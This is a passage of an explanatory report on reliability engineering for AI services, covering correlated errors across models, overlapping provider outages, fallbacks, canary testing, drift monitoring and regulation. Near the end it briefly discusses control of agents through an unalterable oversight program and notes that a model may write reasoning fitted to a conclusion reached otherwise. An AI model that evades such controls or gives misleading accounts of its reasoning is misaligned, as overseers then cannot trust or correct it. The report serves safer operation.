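Agents also make it harder to start again from a clean state. If a connection fails just after an agent has made a payment, retrying could make the payment twice. Tauschek (2026), in *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap*, recommends saving the agent's progress and designing its operations so that repeating them has no further effect. For example, a payment service can refuse a payment number it has already processed. Some actions still can't be undone, such as sending an email that a customer has already read.

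### Programs that failed together

Another way to avoid repeating a mistake is to use a different program as the backup. In N-version programming, several teams write programs from the same specification, and the system accepts the answer that most of the programs give. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the proposal to 1978 and reports that people are trying it again because language models have made extra versions cheap to write. People usually justify the method by arguing that separately written programs fail independently.

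Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 on the same million test cases and compared the results with those of a program that had already been run on several million test cases.

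The programs were very reliable, and six never failed. If failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests. They did so on 1,255, about ten times as many. Eight programs failed together on two of those tests.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong result in borderline cases because computers round numbers. The shared faults involved students from both universities, so having the same teacher does not explain them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone.

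Extra versions still helped. Knight and Leveson's counts imply that a majority vote among three randomly chosen programs would have failed on about 37 tests in a million, compared with 702 for the average program. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one. But one program produced half of all the failures, and the median program failed 97 times, so voting improved on a typical program by less than the average suggests.

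Some supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had misdescribed their work. They had originally warned that the result might not extend to other applications, and said that N-version programming could still be useful if engineers allowed for shared failures.

That allowance is hard to measure for the most critical systems. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that at the reliability such systems need, experiments cannot justify assuming that programs fail independently. By the rule used for the flight plans, it would take about three billion runs without a joint failure to show with 95% confidence that two programs fail together less than once in a billion runs.

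### Models that choose the same wrong answer

Different language models also make many of the same mistakes. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, found that wrong answers were correlated across models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this for hundreds of models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. They took each pair of models, looked only at questions that both got wrong, and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option:

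| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models agreed more often when they came from the same company or were similar in size. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for these shared features. An operator who chooses two highly accurate models from different companies may therefore get less variety than expected.

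A test from October 2026 suggests that models still tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. By comparison, if 15 models were each right 70% of the time and made independent mistakes, their majority vote would be right on 95% of questions.

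The best model's lead over the vote is partly hindsight, since an operator needs questions with known answers to find out which model is best. But for 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer, so a group of models would be very useful to someone who could reliably pick out the correct answers. A programmer with good tests may be able to do that, but a customer with a legal question usually can't.

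Correlated errors also limit how well one model can check another. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grader accepted wrong answers that matched its own. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company.

Knight and Leveson counted how often programs failed on the same test, whether or not their outputs matched. Kim and colleagues counted how often two models gave the same answer to questions both had got wrong. These measures differ, and the HELM figure could never be more than three times chance, so Knight and Leveson's tenfold excess does not show whether the programs or the models were further from independence.

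An operator can send each question to two models and accept their answer only if they agree. How well this works depends on how often both models are wrong and how often they then choose the same wrong answer. Suppose each model is wrong on 10% of four-option questions. If their mistakes were independent and spread evenly over the three wrong options, they would agree on a wrong answer 0.33% of the time. If they are instead both wrong on 5% of questions and choose the same wrong option in 60% of those cases, they agree on a wrong answer 3% of the time, nine times as often. The larger practical difference between the models and the students' programs is that the programs rarely failed, so even ten times the expected number of joint failures was small.

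### Three outages on one morning

A backup provider is more useful against a complete outage, because the application can tell that the first provider has failed. It must also still be working at that moment. On 3 September 2026, three AI providers had trouble at once:

| Provider | Time of incident (UTC) | Explanation the company gave |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 13:26–16:16 | An infrastructure issue |
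| SpaceXAI, which makes the chatbot Grok | 13:30–17:07 | An outage at its Memphis computing centre |
| OpenAI | 14:43–16:55 | A routing error at the start |

According to Anthropic's status updates, reproduced in IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), engineers had identified the cause within 15 minutes. The updates do not name the cause, but Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) gives the company's later explanation. Xinhua also reports that OpenAI's routing error lasted from 14:43 to 15:17. OpenAI's status updates mention a mitigation but do not describe the fault. OpenAI posted the first at 14:58 and the last at 16:55, according to Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026). eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* is the source for the length of Grok's outage.

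SpaceXAI apologised to unnamed "compute partners" as well as to Grok's users, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). Anthropic may have been one of these partners. A SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026) shows that Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity, and Anthropic's errors began within minutes of Grok's. A shared cause is therefore plausible, but neither company had confirmed one in the days after the outage.

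OpenAI's trouble started more than an hour later. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* reports speculation that people had switched to ChatGPT when the other services failed. A surge of traffic could have exposed a routing fault, but the article gives no traffic figures, and a separate fault would also explain what happened. Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no downtime in their cloud services that day. Some users also complained about Google's Gemini, but CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* found no matching incident in Google's service history.

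Chance alone would rarely produce such an overlap. If three providers were each down 0.5% of the time, independently, all three would be down together for about four seconds a year. Outages cluster in working hours, which makes overlaps more likely, but even if every outage fell within the same quarter of the week, all three would be down together for only about a minute a year. The overlap therefore shows that an operator should not simply multiply the providers' outage rates together, although one morning is not enough to identify what the providers shared.

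Conventional services have the same problem. Tauschek recalls that a fault at Google Cloud in June 2025 disrupted several Cloudflare services because Cloudflare kept some of its data in storage that depended on Google. A customer who used one company as a backup for the other could have lost service from both.

AI providers depend on suppliers in the same way. On 21 July 2026, unplanned maintenance by a supplier disrupted an OpenAI login database and reduced its backup capacity (OpenAI, 2026). Two days later, a network failure at a supplier started a disruption that lasted nearly seven hours. OpenAI attributes a second wave of errors to the supplier's automatic defences against attacks.

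### Which backup suits which failure?

A second model is a good backup when the first stops responding. Moving traffic to spare capacity has worked for AI services as it does for other services. When maintenance reduced capacity in one region on 19 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) redirected traffic elsewhere and restored service in about an hour. On 3 September, an Anthropic customer could have switched to OpenAI for the first hour and a quarter, but switching to Grok would have helped little.

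Another model from the same provider may also help if the fault affects only some models. Anthropic did not list Claude Sonnet 5 in the main incident that day, but the model had a separate 22-minute fault, according to IsDown's *Elevated errors for Claude Sonnet 5* (2026), so it was a partial backup at best. Tauschek advises testing a backup in advance on real prompts and tool calls, since a model that answers every request may still do the job badly.

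A rule-based fallback is better when the system can do something safe without knowing the right answer. Knight and Leveson describe two systems that did not have to decide which of their two control programs was right. Railway signals near Gothenburg turned red if the programs disagreed. The Airbus A310's flap-control programs disconnected if their outputs differed by too much, and the crew then followed backup procedures.

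An airline's chatbot could do something similar by showing the written refund policy whenever a check fails. This fallback does not share the model's errors, though it would be wrong if the policy were out of date. The evidence for this approach comes mainly from established engineering practice. Paul and Nandy's test of circuit breakers did not compare written rules with a second model.

A person is the better backup when a case is unusual, the stakes justify the delay, and the person can consult something the model did not have. Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests an hour and sends the doubtful 2% to staff who can each handle 20 an hour, so ten people are enough. If the model goes down and every request has to go to a person, the service would need 500. NATS and Waymo both ran short of people in this way when a few difficult cases became many.

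Human judgement is not fully independent either. The 27 students worked separately and still made many of the same mistakes. Someone who checks a chatbot's answer against the outdated web page it came from is likely to approve the error, but someone who calls the refunds department may catch it.

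## Which operational controls carry over, and which have to change?

Several controls can stop a wrong answer from reaching a customer, the last being a phone call to the refunds department. Operators of conventional software used most of these controls long before language models existed. The table lists them roughly in the order they apply to a request.

| Control | In conventional software | What it catches in an AI system | What it misses | Evidence |
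|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input validation | Rejects data of the wrong type, size or range | Oversized files, prompts that are too long, ambiguous dates | Valid data with a changed meaning, unfamiliar requests, hidden instructions | Strong for format faults, from outages such as Cloudflare's |
| Capacity limits | Delay or refuse work the system can't finish in time | Retry storms, overfull caches | Wrong answers at normal load | Laboratory tests on a few chips |
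| Staged release and rollback | Give a change to a few users and reverse it if errors rise | Crashes, slow replies, large drops in quality | Small drops in quality, faults in both versions | Anthropic's postmortems, which describe missed faults and successful reversals |
| Output checks | Reject impossible results | Bad formats, forbidden prices, invented references | Plausible errors that no rule covers | One laboratory test and engineering practice |
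| Monitoring | Counts errors, crashes and delays | The same faults in the serving stack | Fluent wrong answers | Microsoft's incident records |
| Fallback | Switches to a spare system or a simple rule | Outages and timeouts | Failures with no signal, errors that both systems make | Outage records, but few direct comparisons |
| Human takeover | Gives unusual cases to a person | Cases that the software flags | Cases that nobody flags, sudden surges | The NATS and Waymo incidents |

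### Checks on incoming requests

Detectors for unfamiliar inputs check requests one at a time for any that pass the format checks but are unlike anything the model has handled before. A common design converts each request into an embedding, finds the most similar requests in a reference collection, and flags the new request if even the closest matches are far from it. A company that rents its model rarely has the training data, so it has to compare new requests with its own past ones.

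The operator sets the distance beyond which the detector flags a request. Suppose 95% of familiar requests fall within that limit. If 100 of a day's 10,000 requests are unfamiliar and the detector catches 80 of them, it also flags about 495 familiar ones. Staff then have to look through about 575 requests to find those 80, and the detector misses the other 20. A higher limit would reduce the false alarms but miss more unfamiliar requests.

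A request can also be close to the reference collection and still need a different answer. "I am 64" and "I am 65" have similar embeddings, but if a rail discount starts at 65, only the second speaker qualifies. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) lists shifts in embeddings among the warning signs of drift but gives no rates for missed cases or false alarms. An operator can measure these rates for a detector by mixing unusual requests into ordinary traffic, but the results may not hold for kinds of requests left out of the test.

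Capacity limits need less change, but they have to cover tokens and active conversations as well as requests, as the overload experiments showed. Agents also need a limit on each task, because an agent can retry a failing tool indefinitely. If each call to the model uses 20,000 tokens, a limit of 50 calls caps the task at a million tokens.

### Change control for prompts and settings

Engineers usually record every change to code, review and test it, and release it under a version number so they can return to the previous one. They can easily skip this process for a prompt or an effort setting because changing it doesn't look like programming. But Anthropic made Claude Code worse by adding one line to its prompt about the length of replies and, separately, by lowering the default effort.

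Pan and colleagues advise operators to document every change to a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow and retest whatever it affects, because earlier test results may no longer be valid. The parts also depend on one another. If a system has two versions each of its model, prompt, effort setting, tool set and document index, there are 32 possible combinations, and the operator may have tested only two.

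It is safer to give the whole combination, including the model and the prompt, one version number and roll it all back together. An operator who restores an old prompt but keeps the new model is running an untested system. For a rented model, rollback also depends on the vendor still offering the old version. Rollback doesn't reverse anything an agent has already done, such as sending a payment.

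### How many answers reveal a three-point drop?

Canary releases reveal crashes quickly. If a new version crashes on 5% of requests, the first 100 requests have a 99.4% chance of including at least one crash. A small drop in quality takes far more data. Suppose the old version answers 90% of requests correctly and the new one 87%. The number of answers to check from each version is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.87 × 0.13) / 0.03² ≈ 1,770

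The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of missing the drop at 20%. The two products measure how much the results vary by chance, and 0.03 is the size of the drop. Detecting a one-point drop would take about 14,700 answers from each version.

An operator can reduce the number of requests needed by sending copies of the same live requests to both versions and showing customers only the old version's answers. Neither version can then get harder questions by chance. If the new version corrects 3% of the answers and gets wrong another 6% that the old version got right, about 780 requests are enough to detect that it is worse. This works well for single questions but less well for agents, because two copies of an agent must not both make the same payment.

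The average can also hide a much larger drop for some customers. A three-point drop overall could be a fall from 90% to 60% for one customer in ten. If the operator suspects that this group is affected, comparing about 32 answers given to it before the change with 32 given after would reveal the drop.

### Checking an answer before the customer sees it

According to Pan and colleagues, a Deloitte Australia report for the government contained apparent AI errors, including references to works that did not exist and an invented quotation from a court. Software that looked up every reference and searched the judgment for the quoted words could have caught both. It would not have shown whether a genuine reference supported the sentence that cited it.

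Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) describes guidance for examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States. The guidance warns that AI models can invent statements about fees, rates, account status and policies, and suggests verification where errors would do more harm. A bank could have conventional code insert each rate from its product table so that the model never writes the number, though the model could still choose the wrong product.

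Where no rule can check an answer, the system can abstain, which means passing the question to a person instead of answering it. Coverage is the share of questions the system still answers. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong. These errors include 12 of the 600 questions on which it has high confidence, 38 of the 300 with medium confidence, and 50 of the 100 with low confidence. Staff correctly answer the questions passed to them, at $4 each.

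| Confidence needed to answer | Coverage | Error rate among answers | Total cost if an error costs $20 | Total cost if an error costs $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 100% | 10% | $2,000 | $10,000 |
| Medium or high | 90% | 5.6% | $1,400 | $5,400 |
| High | 60% | 2% | $1,840 | $2,800 |

The system should answer when the chance of an error is below the cost of a staff answer divided by the cost of an error. If a staff answer costs $4, the threshold is 20% when an error costs $20 and 4% when it costs $100. Even the strictest setting lets 12 confident errors through.

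Abstention works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. Pan and colleagues distinguish this from calibration, which is whether stated confidence matches average success. A model that is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to choose which questions it should pass on. The most accurate model in the agent tests by Rabanser and colleagues came close to this pattern. When confidence differs so little between right and wrong answers, abstaining mostly moves work to staff.

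### A drift test on three message lengths

Drift tests compare a whole period's inputs with those from an earlier period. One common statistic, the population stability index, divides the inputs into groups and adds up

(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Take the company that sorts its email into complaints and other messages:

| Message length | Old share | New share | Contribution |
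|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 50% | 30% | 0.102 |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Long | 20% | 40% | 0.139 |

The index is 0.24. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 indicates a small change and one above 0.25 a large one, so this company should probably investigate. But the rule doesn't account for sample size. With only 20 messages from each period, chance alone would produce an average index of about 0.2.

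The index also can't show whether the change affects the model's accuracy. If the model is right on 95% of short and medium messages and 80% of long ones, its accuracy falls from 92% to 89%, but if it handles every length equally well, its accuracy stays the same. The index can't detect concept shift or a vendor's change to the model either, since neither has to alter the messages.

Operators can run the same test on outputs, such as the share of messages the model labels as complaints. This may reveal a change in the model or the prompt, but a rise could equally mean more customers are complaining. Participants in the NIST workshops told Rao and colleagues that they lacked agreed baselines and thresholds for this kind of monitoring. One said it was unclear what an organisation should do after detecting an anomaly.

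### Checking live answers continuously

In 2021, Underwood listed events that should count as breaches of a machine-learning service's targets, including a model that will not load, a model that has become much slower, and a significant change in model quality. Ordinary monitoring covers the first two. Detecting a change in quality requires a random sample of live answers and a way to mark them.

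Complaints and surveys can't replace the random sample. One participant told Rao and colleagues that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. But marking a random sample raises privacy problems, because it involves reading customers' conversations.

If a service gives 10,000 answers a day and its staff can check 100 of them, checking 1,770 answers would take about 18 days. A three-point drop in accuracy would produce about 5,300 extra wrong answers in that time. Running a new test for a drop every day is unreliable, because a 5% chance of a false alarm each day means a 79% chance of at least one in 30 days.

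Sequential tests avoid this by keeping a running total. To detect a drop from 90% to 87%, the operator can add 0.262 for each wrong answer and subtract 0.034 for each right one, never letting the total fall below zero. The total tends to drift down at the old success rate and up after the drop. An alarm set to sound when the total reaches 5 would do so roughly 900 answers after the drop on average, while false alarms would be tens of thousands of answers apart. Factories have used such charts since the 1950s, and the statistics carry over unchanged, but the operator now has to judge whether each answer is right, which is expensive.

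A second model can do some of the marking. If it rejects 80% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones, its rejection rate rises from 12.5% to 14.75% when accuracy falls from 90% to 87%. Detecting that rise takes about 3,650 answers from each period, twice as many as with perfect marking, but a model can mark them in minutes. The operator has to keep using the same version of the marking model, because updating it could change the rejection rate even if the service stayed the same. People also need to mark some of the same answers, since the two models may make the same mistakes.

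### Stopping an agent

When a failure gives no error code, operators can use low confidence or a quality alarm as the signal to switch to a fallback. Agents need a faster control because they can do damage before anyone has checked an answer. Pan and colleagues recommend that every tool call, credential request and outgoing message pass through a separate program that the agent cannot alter or switch off. The program's response should depend on the danger, ranging from writing a log entry to pausing the agent, asking a person, blocking the action or isolating the whole system.

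Naming a human reviewer may provide little protection. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that OCC examiners may ask whether reviewers have enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene. For example, a reviewer who sees only "Approve payment?" can't tell whether the agent has chosen the wrong account. According to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), American regulators have also been asking banks how they would shut down autonomous systems.

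### What authorities require or advise

A letter known as SR 11-7 was the main American guidance on banks' models from 2011 until 17 April 2026, when the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The new guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. It excludes rule-based software that has no such theory behind it.

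According to the guidance, banks generally validate a model before first using it, then compare its outputs with real outcomes and keep monitoring it. The comparison suits a model that predicts whether borrowers will repay, since the bank eventually finds out whether they did. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing. The guidance therefore covers a bank's fraud classifier as a model, but not its payment rules or chatbot. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is not enforceable, though supervisors can still act against unsafe practices.

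The OCC issued its framework for generative and agentic AI on 4 November 2026. Steptoe stresses that the framework guides examiners and creates no new requirements. In it, the OCC recognises that validating a system once may not be enough when its outputs vary, or when a new prompt, a model update or a vendor's change alters its behaviour. The OCC treats AI as both model and software, and puts most weight on what a system can do. Its example, reported in National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*, is that a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions might be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

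The EU's AI Act has rules for complete AI systems and separate ones for general-purpose models. For systems it classes as high-risk, Article 15 requires suitable accuracy, robustness and security throughout their life, and mentions backups as one way to achieve robustness. Article 72 requires providers to monitor these systems after sale, and Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days in the Act's 2024 text.

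An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed much of this. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the high-risk requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, but the amendment also postponed the rules that define high-risk systems, so the two articles should have little effect before those dates. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that providers also no longer have to follow an official template for their monitoring plans.

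The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It has no separate category for AI models and treats them as software. Firms must record, test and approve changes to their systems, manage the risks from technology suppliers, and report major incidents. The change rules could reasonably cover a new prompt in a credit system. The incident rules fit AI less well, because they focus on events that compromise a system's security and harm data or services. An outage at an AI supplier could easily qualify, but it is doubtful whether a chatbot that stays online while quoting wrong rates would.

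NIST's non-binding 2026 report on monitoring treats AI partly as ordinary software and partly as something different. In it, Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories. Operational monitoring covers the infrastructure, as it would for any software, while functionality monitoring covers whether the system still does its job. The other four are human factors, security, compliance and large-scale effects. The report mostly documents problems and gives operators few methods for solving them.

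### Failures per mile and per tool call

Pan and colleagues argue in a September 2026 review that reliability engineers can start with methods they already have, such as listing possible failures in advance, testing under deliberately harsh conditions, and tracking whether each repair reduces failures. Some terms need a wider meaning. A repair might involve retraining a model or narrowing a permission, and engineers might measure exposure, the amount of use during which a failure could occur, in miles, hours of work or tool calls.

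Records of self-driving cars in California show why exposure matters. Companies had to report each disengagement, when a test car left autonomous mode. Pan and colleagues analysed reports from December 2017 to November 2019:

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | No clear change |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −14% |
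| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | No clear change |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the fewest per mile. Its estimated rate fell by about 2% a month, but its monthly counts varied about twice as much as a simple random process would predict. After Pan and colleagues allowed for this, they could not distinguish the fall from no change. The figures are not a safety ranking, because a disengagement is not a crash and the record omits dangerous driving that didn't lead to a disengagement.

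No comparable public record exists for AI agents. Pan and colleagues found registries of incidents, which engineers can use to look up similar cases. Engineers can't use them to calculate failure rates, because the registries don't record how much the systems were used. Controlled experiments mostly use simulated tasks or faults that the researchers created. As a result, practitioners have good reasons to limit an agent's permissions or control its memory, but no measurements of how much either step reduces failures in production.

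Pan and colleagues also want to count a correct answer as a failure if it rests on invalid reasoning. They warn that a model may write its reasoning to fit a conclusion it reached in some other way, so these failures would be hard to measure, while unsafe actions are easier to count.

An operator can start keeping such a record without waiting for a public one. Suppose an agent made 12 unsafe tool calls in 40,000 before a repair and six in 60,000 after it. The rate fell by two thirds, from 0.30 to 0.10 per 1,000 calls. If the repair had no effect and the calls were independent, a fall at least that large would happen by chance about 2% of the time. But if all 12 earlier calls came from a single session, the record would be very little evidence about the repair, so the operator also needs to record which session each call came from.
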